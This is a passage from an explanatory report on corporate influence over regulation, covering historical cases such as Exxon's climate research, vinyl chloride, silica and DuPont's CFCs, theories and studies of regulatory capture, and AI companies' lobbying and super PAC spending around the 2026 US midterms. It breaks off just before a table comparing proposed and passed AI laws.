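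Meanwhile, Exxon publicly cast doubt on this kind of work. In 1999 its chief executive, Lee Raymond, said climate projections rested on unproven models or sheer speculation. In the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *New study in 'Science' puts a number on what Exxon knew* (2023), Supran accuses the company of exaggerating uncertainties and of "feigning ignorance" about whether anyone would be able to measure human-caused warming. Supran and colleagues note that the main American oil and gas trade association had also known of the danger since at least the 1950s, the coal industry since at least the 1960s, and GM and Ford since at least the 1970s.

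ExxonMobil denies that it hid what it knew, and some of the projections had appeared in scientific journals. In 2019 a New York judge cleared the company of misleading investors about the costs of climate rules, though that case was not about what it had told the public. The Rockefeller Family Fund, which has supported campaigns against the company, helped fund the study, but anyone can check the projections against temperature records.

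A better objection is that the accuracy figures rely on hindsight, since a manager who read one of these projections in 1982 could not have known it would prove right. But the company's scientists were getting much the same results as academic and government scientists, so by the late 1990s the company had little basis for dismissing the projections as speculation.

This delay continues in the United States, which still has no federal tax or general cap on carbon dioxide. In 1989 oil, coal, car and other companies formed the Global Climate Coalition, which campaigned against the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty to cut emissions. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it. A bill to cap emissions passed the House of Representatives in 2009 but died in the Senate after lobbying. The economists Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode have tried to measure the effect of that lobbying. Fossil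 fuel companies found it easier to resist such rules because cutting emissions would have raised prices for nearly every voter, mostly to prevent harm to people in other countries or not yet born.

### Vinyl chloride

Workers in the 1970s faced a more immediate danger from vinyl chloride, the gas used to make the plastic PVC. *Society of the Plastics Industry, Inc. v. Occupational Safety & Health Administration* (Clark, 1975), an appeals court ruling by a retired Supreme Court justice, describes the industry's record. In 1949 a Soviet study found liver damage in 15 of 45 vinyl chloride workers. Scientists at Dow Chemical found liver abnormalities in animals that had breathed the gas at 100 parts per million (ppm), and in 1961 Dow recommended a limit of 50 ppm, but the rest of the industry kept to 500. In 1970 University of Michigan researchers hired by the manufacturers' trade association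 also recommended 50 ppm, again without effect.

By January 1973 American companies had learned that European experiments were finding kidney and liver tumours in rats at 250 ppm, half the level that American workers could legally breathe. They did not tell the government's workplace health institute until July. The Environmental Law Reporter (1975) points out that the European producers had shared the results in confidence, but that hardly excuses six months of silence while people were still breathing the gas. Trade association minutes from that January, quoted by the campaign group EWG, record an agreement to announce new research to the press without mentioning the European studies or cancer.

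The delay ended because workers died of a very rare cancer. A more common one might have gone unnoticed. In January 1974 the manufacturer B.F. Goodrich reported that three workers from one plant in Louisville, Kentucky, had died of angiosarcoma of the liver, which then struck no more than 30 people a year in the United States. In April the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates American workplaces, imposed an emergency limit of 50 ppm. Within days the industry's own study found the same cancer in mice at that level. This time the trade association told the government promptly, and in October OSHA set a permanent limit of 1 ppm.

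Industry representatives had predicted that strict limits on vinyl chloride would be disastrous. The Cry Wolf Project, which collects such forecasts, quotes the manufacturers' association arguing in March 1974 that anything below 50 ppm would be "simply a requirement for liquidation of a major industry". A representative of Hooker Chemical expected at least 50,000 job losses. A study for the plastics industry estimated that up to 2.2 million jobs would be lost if production stopped altogether. OSHA's *Standard for Exposure to Vinyl Chloride* (1974) notes that industry spokesmen "universally claimed" that producers could not consistently stay below 1 ppm through engineering. The agency agreed that they couldn't do so immediately, but judged that they would in time. Goodrich had already cut average exposure at several plants from 35–40 ppm to about 12 ppm in a few months.

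Congress's Office of Technology Assessment later compared the forecasts with what happened in *Gauging Control Technology and Regulatory Impacts in Occupational Safety and Health* (1995). The most credible estimate of the cost of compliance was about $1 billion, but the actual cost was between $228 million and $278 million. The main producers complied within 18 months. Part of the explanation is that a company introduced a process within a year that removed leftover gas from the plastic and also improved production. Forecasters had based their estimates on the equipment they knew about, but the strict rule gave engineers a reason to invent something cheaper.

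The $1 billion estimate came from a consultant working for OSHA, though campaigners often use this case to show that industries inflate their costs. The consultant drew partly on surveys of the industry, which knew the plants best but had a reason to be pessimistic. In another case, the Office of Technology Assessment found that textile mills spent only about $83 million a year to meet a 1978 limit on cotton dust, against OSHA's estimate of $280 million. But such forecasts are not always wrong. Companies that recycled lead had also argued that a strict limit on lead in the air was unachievable, and in 1994 most of their plants still exceeded even the previous limit. The technology OSHA had counted on had not become available, and the companies had spent much less on engineering than OSHA expected.

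Disputes about a hazard can continue after a rule is in place, as they did with vinyl chloride. Sass, Castleman and Wallinga (2005), in *Vinyl Chloride*, accused the EPA of relying on the chemical industry when it reviewed the gas in 2000 and cut its estimate of the cancer risk tenfold. Price (2005), in *Vinyl Chloride and U.S. EPA Research*, replied for the industry's trade association that their paper had ignored recent studies supporting the agency. An outsider can't settle that dispute just by asking who paid whom, because the recent studies may have been sound even though their findings suited the industry.

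### Silica

OSHA regulated vinyl chloride nine months after Goodrich's report, but it took 45 years to replace its first limits on silica, a dust that scars the lungs of workers who breathe it while cutting stone or concrete. Congress had held hearings on silica decades earlier, after it killed hundreds of men who were digging a tunnel at Hawks Nest, West Virginia, in the early 1930s. OSHA's 1971 limits amounted to roughly 100 micrograms per cubic metre of air in most industries and 250 in construction. In 1974 the government's workplace health institute recommended 50 for all workers, the limit OSHA finally set in 2016.

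In the 1970s, sandblasting businesses formed the Silica Safety Association, which fought a proposal to ban sand in blasting. After OSHA proposed a lower limit on silica exposure in 2013, construction groups estimated that it would cost their industry about $5 billion a year, roughly ten times the agency's estimate. Industry groups challenged the final rule in court and lost in 2017.

But most of this delay could have happened without a conspiracy. OSHA is a small agency that must show, industry by industry, that each rule is feasible, and it spent years on other hazards. The White House alone held the draft silica rule for two and a half years from 2011. Silicosis also usually takes more than a decade to develop, and its victims worked for thousands of different employers, so there was no cluster of cases like the one in Louisville to press regulators to act.

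Delay still benefited employers. OSHA estimated that the 2016 rule would cost them about $1 billion a year and bring annual benefits worth $8.7 billion, mostly by preventing more than 600 deaths a year. On those figures, each year of delay saved employers about $1 billion and denied workers the much larger benefits. An industry in this position can profit from lobbying that only delays a rule, even if it expects to lose in the end.

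### DuPont and the ozone layer

DuPont eventually gave up a harmful product before the law required it to. It was the world's biggest producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators, aerosols and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. DuPont called this unproven and opposed restrictions, but also promised in newspaper advertisements to stop production if credible evidence showed that CFCs were a danger to health.

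For more than a decade DuPont behaved much like the others. After the United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978, the company helped lead an industry alliance against further limits. In 1986, a year after British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, it began to support an international limit. Governments agreed to halve CFC production in the Montreal Protocol of 1987. In March 1988 DuPont told three senators that the evidence did not justify stopping production altogether. Later that month a NASA-led panel reported that ozone was also thinning over the northern hemisphere, and within days DuPont announced that it would end production.

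DuPont had been one of the manufacturers that sued to stop the reduction of lead in petrol a decade earlier, so conscience alone does not explain its position on CFCs. It had less to lose from a ban than a cigarette or oil company would. CFCs brought in only about 2 percent of its revenue, while a cigarette or oil company would have had little left to sell. CFCs were also a cheap commodity that many firms could make, and DuPont was well placed to develop substitutes that would sell at higher prices. A ban would create the market for those substitutes, as the business scholars James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argued in a 1997 study of the company's strategy.

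DuPont had another reason to favor an international limit on every major producer, which was that it protected the company from the kind of undercutting that Hart and Zingales describe. If DuPont alone had stopped making CFCs, its rivals could have supplied its customers, and the ozone layer would have been little better off. DuPont also feared that the United States would act alone and leave foreign producers free to continue.

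The evidence also mattered, because without the ozone hole there would probably have been no ban to profit from. But by 1988 the science and DuPont's interests both favored a ban, so we cannot tell from this case what the company would have done if they had conflicted. Some of the substitutes it sold, the hydrofluorocarbons, turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to phase those down too.

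### How often do industries behave this way?

These cases are famous because the harm came to light, so they are a poor guide to how often companies behave this way. Historians seldom write about a manufacturer that withdrew a solvent after a bad test result. Suppose 100 industries discover they are hurting people, and 20 fight the evidence while 80 quietly fix the problem. If historians write about 15 of the 20 that fought and only 4 of the 80 that didn't, nearly four in five case histories will describe an industry that fought, although only one in five did. Even in the vinyl chloride industry, Dow spent more than a decade recommending a limit that its competitors ignored.

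People also forget cases in which an industry was right to object. When the US government moved to ban the sweetener saccharin in 1977 because it caused bladder tumours in rats, manufacturers protested that rats were a poor guide to people. Vinyl chloride producers had made a similar argument, and people died. But the saccharin manufacturers turned out to be right. In 2000, after scientists found that the tumours came from a process that does not occur in humans, Congress stopped requiring a warning label. An official who distrusted every such objection because of tobacco would have been wrong about saccharin.

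The bias can also run the other way. Outsiders know so much about cigarette companies because of a leak and a series of lawsuits, and most industries have never had to open their files. Some may have hidden a hazard so well, or caused harm so hard to trace, that no one has connected it to them. An industry with a clean record may therefore not have been honest.

The length of a delay is also weak evidence of what an industry achieved, since nobody can observe when the rule would have arrived without the industry's opposition. To measure how common or effective this behaviour is, a researcher would have to start with a list of proposed rules, chosen without regard to their outcomes, and find out who opposed each one and what happened to it.

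## How does regulatory capture work, and how often does corporate money win?

Political scientists have compiled lists of policy fights, and companies lose more of them than the histories of tobacco and lead would suggest. But an industry can lose many fights and still shape the rules that matter most to it, so the number of wins depends on how a win is defined.

### What counts as capture

Regulatory capture happens when a regulated industry's influence causes policy to go against the public interest. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) adapts this definition from earlier social science. Lobbying isn't capture if the resulting policy serves the public. DuPont lobbied for an international limit on CFCs and stood to profit from it, but the limit helped protect the ozone layer. A bad policy isn't capture either if officials misjudged a danger without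 any influence from industry.

In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) set a stricter standard of proof. Anyone who alleges capture should say what the public interest required, specifically enough that they could be proved wrong, and show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest. They should also show that the industry intended this shift and did enough to cause a good part of it. Carpenter and Moss think people often skip this last step and treat a motive as proof. In 1892, for instance, the corporate lawyer Richard Olney wrote to a railroad president advising him not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, because the commission would increasingly take the railroads' view as it aged. Scholars have quoted the letter for decades as evidence that the railroads captured the commission, although it only shows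 what Olney expected to happen.

Later research can overturn a famous claim of capture. In 1927 American radio regulators refused to open more of the spectrum to broadcasting. This suited existing stations, and many people have blamed the stations' influence. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, report that later studies found no evidence of improper pressure, and that every major interest group, including listeners, had supported the decision. The strict standard will also miss some real capture, as its proponents accept, because the proof of intent is often in files that companies keep private.

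The public interest is hard to define. In an article for ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, Carpenter suggests measuring it by the laws Congress has passed. An industry would then capture an agency by pulling it away from the purpose of those laws. This measure works well for an agency that enforces an old statute, but less well when few statutes cover a new industry or when the industry helped write the law.

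Capture also comes in degrees. Suppose a rule has benefits of 10 and costs of 4, for a net gain of 6. If an industry wins exemptions that reduce the gain by 3, the public is still better off than with no rule, and Carpenter and Moss call the capture weak. If the industry distorts the rule enough to reduce the gain by 8, the public is 2 worse off than with no rule, and the capture is strong. Only strong capture justifies scrapping a rule, and even then, replacing it may be better than having no rule. They suspect that most regulators suffer from some weak capture and that strong capture is rare, though their demanding standard of proof would make any capture look rarer.

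### Why five firms can defeat 200 million people

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why a small group can defeat a much larger one that has more at stake in total. Suppose a rule is worth $1 a year to each of 200 million people and costs five firms $20 million a year each. The public would gain $200 million a year and the firms would lose $100 million, so the rule is worth having. But hardly anyone will spend an evening reading about a rule worth $1 to them.

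The firms have good reason to read about the rule. If a $4 million campaign raised the chance of defeating it by 25 percentage points, the campaign would be worth $5 million to a single firm in the first year alone, so that firm would pay for all of it even if the other four gave nothing. The same change in the odds is worth 25 cents to one member of the public.

The public could outspend the firms, since ten cents from everyone would raise $20 million. But people would benefit from the rule whether or not they paid, so most would keep their ten cents and hope others gave. Economists call this free riding. Firms are tempted to do it too, but five firms can easily see which of them hasn't paid.

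Olson's logic alone implies that the public should almost never get protective laws, yet Congress passed strict ones on air pollution and workplace safety in 1970. Campaign groups, unions and journalists do some of the monitoring and lobbying on the public's behalf, and politicians can win votes by taking up causes people already care about. Harm is also rarely spread as evenly as in the example. US agencies value a life at roughly $10 million, so a rule that prevented 20 deaths a year would be worth about $1 to each of 200 million people on average. But the relatives of people who died for lack of the rule would care far more than that, and would have good reason to organize if they knew the cause.

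### Rules that industries want

George Stigler, a Chicago economist who later won the Nobel prize, used this logic to explain why regulation exists. Stigler (1971) argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that industries generally acquire the regulations that govern them, which are "designed and operated primarily for" their benefit. The industry gives a political party votes and resources, such as campaign donations, and in return gets to use the power to coerce, which only the state has.

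Elections don't prevent such deals, because people vote for representatives, not individual policies. Stigler observed that a politician who denies ten large industries their favours will face all ten campaigning for a more obliging opponent. The people who mildly dislike each favour won't form a coalition to defend that politician.

A cash subsidy is the obvious favour for an industry to seek, but it attracts new firms that then share it. Limits on entry keep the gains for existing firms. By Stigler's figures, quotas on imported oil cost American consumers about $5 billion a year, although half as much in cash would have been equally attractive to the industry. He argued that refiners preferred quotas because they would have had to share the cash with every new refinery. He also noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed any new major airline to start since the board's creation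 in 1938.

One of Stigler's statistical tests concerned the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking business from the railroads. Trucks competed best over short distances, and states with shorter average rail journeys set lower limits. But states also set higher limits where more farmers owned trucks and where roads were better, and better roads are a sound public reason for a higher limit. Together the three factors explained about half of the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. These results suggest a contest among several interests more than one interest buying the rules it wanted. Stigler also studied when states began to license 11 occupations, and described those results as "not robust".

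*George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, by Carrigan and Coglianese, points out that Stigler's article never used the phrase "regulatory capture", although people now identify it with the idea. A ProMarket essay on its fiftieth anniversary puts overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses. Stigler thought researchers should infer a rule's purpose from who gained from it. Carpenter and Moss quote the economist Roger Noll's objection that every rule moves money from some people to others, so anyone who looks for winners will find them.

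The theory is weakest at explaining why regulation begins. Another article in ProMarket (2021) observes that industries have opposed too many new rules for the theory to explain them all, and that economists still have no good account of when regulation begins or ends. Cigarette and chemical companies, for example, spent decades resisting the rules imposed on them. Stigler regarded burdensome rules as exceptions, but he was writing just as the United States was creating agencies to protect health and the environment across many industries at once. Such rules cost most firms money and protect few of them from competitors.

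### Weaker rules, information and shared culture

Carpenter and Moss call it corrosive capture when an industry weakens rules or their enforcement. They think this is now probably much more common than attempts to get more regulation. In one plausible example, from the years before the financial crisis of 2007–2009, two federal banking regulators ruled that federal law overrode state mortgage laws for the banks they supervised, which is known as preemption. Banks could also choose the legal form that put them under the most lenient regulator.

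Companies can capture regulators without bribing anyone. Dal Bó (2006), in *Regulatory Capture*, reviews models in which officials hope for jobs in the industry they regulate, or companies pressure them. A company might threaten to sue an agency or fund a politician's opponent, and if the threat works, it doesn't have to spend money carrying it out.

Companies can influence even officials who want nothing from them, because they know things the officials don't. Suppose a safety rule would bring benefits worth $7 per unit sold and cost $4, but only the firms know the cost. If they say it is $10, an honest regulator who believes them will reject a worthwhile rule. The political scientist Nolan McCarty argues in Carpenter and Moss's book that relying on the industry in complex fields can still be better for the public than banning the activity or leaving it unregulated. A decision that favours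 the industry may therefore result from the regulator's lack of information rather than from capture.

In the same book, the legal scholar James Kwak describes cultural capture, in which officials absorb an industry's worldview and sincerely believe that helping it serves the public. They may share friends and backgrounds with the people they regulate, or look up to them as experts. This is the hardest kind of capture to prove, because officials who changed their minds for good reasons would behave in much the same way. Carpenter and Moss would still want evidence that companies set out to shape officials' thinking and that this harmed the public.

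### Whose wishes become policy?

The best-known attempt to measure influence on policy is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. Gilens had collected survey questions from 1981 to 2002 about 1,779 proposed changes to American policy and checked whether each change happened within four years. He estimated support for each proposal among people at the median income and at the 90th percentile, and recorded the positions of 43 prominent interest groups. When Gilens and Page analysed all three together, affluent people and interest groups appeared to have substantial influence and average citizens almost none. Many journalists concluded that the United States was an oligarchy.

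But affluent and middle-income Americans mostly want the same things. Their levels of support for the proposals have a correlation of 0.94, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell exactly together. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, in *When Do the Rich Win*, found that the two groups agreed more than 90 percent of the time, and that the rich won 53 percent of the disagreements. With fewer than 180 disagreements, a split of 53 to 47 could easily be chance. Bashir (2015), in *Testing Inferences about American Politics*, stresses that Gilens and Page were making a causal claim, that average citizens get what they want only when more powerful people happen to want it too. This is difficult to establish when the groups' opinions are so alike.

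In earlier work, Gilens had tried to avoid this problem by studying only proposals on which support among rich and poor differed by more than 10 percentage points. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, shows that this restriction distorts the results. At any given level of support, proposals that affluent people liked more than poor people did were more likely to pass, and these tended to have low support among the poor. Proposals that the poor liked more tended to have high support among them, but passed less often. Within each set, proposals with more support from the poor were more likely to pass. Combining the two sets hides this pattern, an example of Simpson's paradox, and makes politicians seem to ignore the poor.

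Enns tested Gilens's method on simulated data in which policy responded equally to both groups, and got nearly the same result as Gilens got from real data. The numbers below measure how strongly each group's support predicts that a proposal will pass, where zero means it has no predictive value.

| Data and method | Poor (10th percentile) | Affluent (90th percentile) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real data, Gilens's method | 0.02 | 0.46 |
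| Simulated data with equal influence, Gilens's method | −0.01 | 0.49 |
| Real data, Enns's correction | 0.33 | 0.31 |

The correction does not prove that the poor have as much influence as the affluent. When Enns simulated politicians who listened only to the affluent, the corrected method still showed the poor having influence, because the two groups' opinions were too similar to separate. Enns also argues that Gilens and Page's 2014 approach depends on an uncertain estimate of measurement error. The data therefore cannot show which income group politicians follow.

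They also contain almost nothing about the very rich. A family at the 90th percentile earned about $155,000 in 2022, which two schoolteachers might make together. In *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated…”*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2026) finds it hard to imagine that influence doesn't rise a lot between that income and the top. Enns agrees, but replies that studying the 90th percentile cannot show that influence rises above it.

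Using Gilens's record of interest groups, Enns found that policy tended to follow both public opinion and the positions of business groups. The odds that a proposal would pass were about 22 times as high at the highest level of public support in the data as at the lowest. The same comparison gave a ratio of about 11 for business groups and about 3 for groups with a mass membership. The difference between the figures for the public and business groups was not statistically significant.

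These are correlations, and they may understate the power of business. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Affluent Authoritarianism* objects that Gilens's list left out the most powerful business lobbies, such as the Business Roundtable, and that individual firms pay for most lobbying anyway. One reader of Gelman's post pointed out that survey questions mostly concern proposals already under discussion. The data therefore miss ideas that never got that far and technical issues that pollsters have no reason to ask about.

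### Does the richer side win?

For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues followed lobbying campaigns on 98 issues between 1999 and 2002. They chose the issues by asking a random sample of Washington lobbyists, weighted towards the busiest, what they had most recently worked on. On about 60 percent of the issues, policy had not changed by the end. Money and other resources were only weakly related to success, and the side that spent more on lobbying won only about half the time.

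One reason is that rich groups often oppose each other or side with poor ones. Another is that existing policy reflects earlier contests. A company that won a tax break 20 years ago only has to stop Congress from removing it, and if it succeeds, the researchers will record no change. So the 60 percent includes many cases in which well-funded groups got what they wanted.

*Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003), by the political scientists Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder, argues that companies would give far more if donations could reliably buy a share of federal spending. Candidates, parties and groups spent about $3 billion on the national elections of 2000, when the federal government was spending about $1.8 trillion a year. Most corporate donors gave candidates much less than the law allowed, and individuals supplied most of the money. The paper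 also reviews about 40 studies of donations and votes in Congress. About three-quarters of the time, donations either had no statistically significant effect or went with votes against the donor's interests. Party, personal belief and constituents' wishes explained legislators' votes much better. The paper concludes that most people donate because they like taking part, which is much the same reason they join a cause.

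The study's evidence is weaker on other kinds of influence. Many companies spend more on lobbying than on donations, and lobbyists may change a bill's wording before legislators vote on it. Low spending could also mean that threats work, since a company known to have $100 million ready may not need to spend it. The study also predates super PACs, committees that since 2010 have been allowed to raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates.

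In *The social cost of lobbying over climate policy* (2019), Meng and Rode estimate that lobbying cut the chance of the failed 2009 emissions bill, known as Waxman–Markey, becoming law by 13 percentage points, from 55 percent to 42. They used prices from a betting market on whether a cap on emissions would become law to track the bill's chances. To estimate whether each company stood to gain or lose, they looked at how its share price moved when those chances changed, and they compared the result with its spending on lobbying. Companies that expected to lose from the bill lobbied more effectively than those that expected to gain.

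Meng and Rode put the resulting climate damage at $60 billion on average, which implies that the bill was worth about $460 billion (60 divided by 0.13). The estimate covers only one bill and depends on a model of how companies decide what to spend. But it suggests how money can matter a great deal and still appear to have little effect in a study like Baumgartner's. If half of 98 campaigns were well funded and half were not, a difference of 13 points in their success rates could easily be due to chance.

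### Where money works best

Companies seem to have more success blocking changes than making them. An American bill usually has to get through committees, two chambers of Congress and the president, and opponents need to stop it only once. If a bill faces five stages and has an 80 percent chance of surviving each, its overall chance is about 33 percent. Opponents who fully control one stage reduce that to zero, while supporters who fully control one raise it only to 41 percent. The public faces these obstacles too. Gilens and Page found that even when 80 percent of people favoured a change, it happened only about 43 percent of the time.

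Money also works best on obscure questions. Few voters have views on them, so a legislator risks little by doing what a company asks. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper found that corporate managers in several countries usually got the takeover rules they wanted when voters took little interest. Obscurity can even help companies change the law, as in 2004, when Congress let American companies bring home foreign profits at a reduced tax rate for a limited time. Raquel Alexander and two colleagues calculated in 2009 that the companies they studied saved about $220 in tax for every dollar they had spent lobbying for the tax break. Some of those savings might have come without lobbying, so the true return was probably lower.

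Public attention can reduce this advantage. Moss and Carpenter describe research by Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer on how the federal mine safety agency responded to accidents. Enforcement depended on the agency's political leaders and on how much the public cared about mine safety, in ways that industry influence could not explain.

### What to expect from a new industry

A new industry with few rules only has to prevent new laws to keep its freedom. Officials depend on it for information, and most voters will never read the technical details. If a few large firms dominate the industry, as they do in frontier AI, they can organize as easily as the five in Olson's example. The people who would benefit from protection are scattered, and many may not know they are at risk. We should expect companies to resist binding rules at first or offer voluntary ones instead, then try to shape a law's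 definitions and exemptions once it looks likely to pass.

Stigler's theory predicts that the leading firms will ask for licences or tests that newcomers can't afford. Dickinson (2026) makes a similar argument about AI in *Law Proofing the Future*, warning that early laws aimed at a particular technology tend to entrench the largest companies. He would rather leave most problems to general law, such as the right to sue for harm. Fixed costs fall hardest on small firms. A $10 million safety test would take 0.1 percent of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion, and all the revenue of one that earns $10 million. But the test might prevent serious harm, so its effect on small rivals would not prove capture. Relying on general law would also suit large companies that want no new rules.

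Both predictions become less certain if voters follow the subject closely or if the companies want different things, as DuPont and other CFC producers might have if the United States had acted alone. The predictions could also come true one after the other. An industry might fight every rule while it thinks it can win, then support a mild national law that overrides stricter local ones, as tobacco companies did when they won state laws that stopped towns from going further. The mild law would then be the status quo, and anyone who wanted a stronger one would have to get it through every stage again.

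## How are AI companies trying to shape their own rules?

AI companies have done much of what theories of regulatory capture predict. They have lobbied to weaken and delay laws, and several want a national law that would override stricter state ones. But they disagree about how much regulation there should be, some fund opposing political campaigns, and they have lost several expensive fights.

### Interviews and news reports

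Companies do much of their lobbying in private, so researchers rely on people who have seen it or on press coverage. In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts, most of them American, about how industry was influencing US policy. Experts in 15 interviews named agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems and solutions policymakers consider. For example, companies warned that regulation would help China win an AI race, or published their own safety policies that lawmakers might copy. A former congressional staffer said that companies like to argue over technical details, where they know far more than the people they are arguing with. Other common answers were direct advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners (13 interviews), influence through academic research (10) and the selective release of information (9).

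Most of the experts did not think that industry had already captured American AI policy. They worried mainly that the United States would end up with weak AI rules or none, and only three interviews mentioned companies using regulation to hurt their competitors. The researchers did not contact anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models, so the results show how outsiders saw the companies. The results are also nearly three years old. Only four experts considered donations important at the time, and a fifth correctly predicted that they would become important.

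In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 "mechanisms" of capture, from lobbying and bribery to hyping a technology, and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The most common recurring argument against regulation, that it stifles innovation, appeared in 16 percent of the articles.

The count of 249 depends heavily on which articles the researchers read. They took 25 from a collection they had assembled on regulation and industry influence. The other 75 were Reuters reports from around the time of three international AI summits and the negotiations over Europe's AI law. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the first group but only 3 percent of the Reuters reports.

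The count also depends on the researchers' judgement. Two researchers labelled each article independently and chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100. They agreed on at least one mechanism in another 44 articles and on none in the remaining 35, then settled their differences by discussion. Some of the mechanisms are also not capture in the usual sense. One of the most common was disregarding existing laws, such as those on copyright and privacy. A company that breaks a law may do a lot of harm, but it has not changed policy. Birhane and colleagues state that they do not measure how much capture occurs, yet their advice that policymakers treat it as an emergency would need that evidence.

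### Lobbying in Washington

Companies that lobby the US government must report their spending every quarter. Meta spent $26.29 million in 2025, more than any other company in any industry, according to Bloomberg figures quoted in *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. In the second quarter of 2026 it spent nearly $6 million, according to the campaign group Issue One. Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent $5.3 million, Microsoft about $3 million, Anthropic $1.97 million, Nvidia $1.25 million and OpenAI $1.2 million. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta again spent the most of the big technology companies in the third quarter, at $5.9 million.

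The specialist AI companies spend less on lobbying, but their budgets are growing quickly. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) found that Anthropic spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. The watchdog group POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* put the combined spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million in the third quarter, up 61 percent on a year earlier and 23 percent on the second quarter. That implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, but Issue One's figures for the same companies total $4.4 million, so the two groups must count differently.

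These totals cover everything the companies lobby about, which in Meta's case includes much besides AI. Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) tried to count only AI-related work and found that Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from it in 2025. Even that is small compared with what the companies have at stake. The $1.97 million Anthropic spent was about 0.01 percent of its revenue in the following quarter, so the company could afford to lobby far more if it thought this would help.

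Companies' access to officials may matter more than their spending. Wei and colleagues cite findings that industry hired 85 percent of the people who lobbied on AI in Washington in 2023, and that 77 percent of senior European Commission officials' registered meetings on AI that year were with industry. Such one-sided contact makes cultural capture more likely, even if every meeting is proper.

### Super PACs in the 2026 midterms

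Two networks of super PACs dominated the AI industry's spending on the congressional elections of November 2026. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state ones. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the group's aim as blocking state AI rules and punishing the lawmakers who push them. Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, has backing from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million. The company gave millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that it did not spend the money on elections. This condition has limited effect if the nonprofit can spend other donors'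 money on elections.

Published totals for this money differ because they count different things. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts the over $180 million that AI companies, executives and investors had given to super PACs and to groups that do not disclose their donors. White (2026), in *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*, counts the $79 million that AI-focused super PACs had spent on races for 68 federal seats by November 3. Sledge counts only the $50.7 million that the two main networks spent in primaries.

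Some larger figures include spending by the cryptocurrency industry, such as the $250 million that crypto and AI super PACs together spent on federal races. White warns in *Tech Influence Watch* against adding donations to spending, because that counts the same money twice. The federal totals also leave out state elections, where Chenoweth (2026) reports in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* that super PACs on both sides of the AI debate have been active too.

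The most expensive contest for the two AI networks was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's law on frontier AI, and that Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge's total for the two is slightly lower, at $21.3 million. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

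Leading the Future helped defeat its best-known opponent but did not get an ally in his place, and the side that spent nearly twice as much lost. The campaign may still deter legislators in other states, who now know that sponsoring an AI bill could attract an $8 million campaign against them. If any of them quietly drop a bill for that reason, it won't appear in a record of wins and losses.

The networks were much less visible in the general election. By late October only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races, according to Sledge. His sources thought the companies had realized how unpopular AI had become. The competitive race that drew the most money was in South Carolina, where groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican senator Darline Graham. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline".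 On the same night voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures.

Reporters generally treated the results as a defeat for the industry. In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) wrote that Democrats won control of Congress while pro-AI super PACs struggled to turn money into victories. In *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, White (2026) counted nine losses in the first twelve competitive races called, with $74.7 million spent on the losing side. But about $64 million of that was crypto money spent on one Ohio Senate race, so the total is weak evidence of how the AI industry fared.

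Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost had records it rated favourable to AI. This would be stronger evidence if the article also gave the share of winning Republicans with such records. In a good year for Democrats, many Republicans would have lost whatever their views on AI. The AI super PACs also supported both parties. By White's count, $50.2 million of their $79 million went to help Democrats, and in Colorado a Democrat whom Public First supported unseated a Republican.

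Win rates are a poor measure of what the donors gained. White found that crypto and AI super PACs spent money in 105 contests whose outcome was never in doubt and in only 44 competitive ones. Spending in a safe seat cannot change who wins, but it can earn the gratitude of someone who will vote on the industry's rules. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. The next Congress's votes on AI will be a better test of whether it worked than the election was.

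### What lawmakers proposed and what passed

AI companies have had more success in changing laws than in stopping them. The table compares some earlier proposals with what happened.

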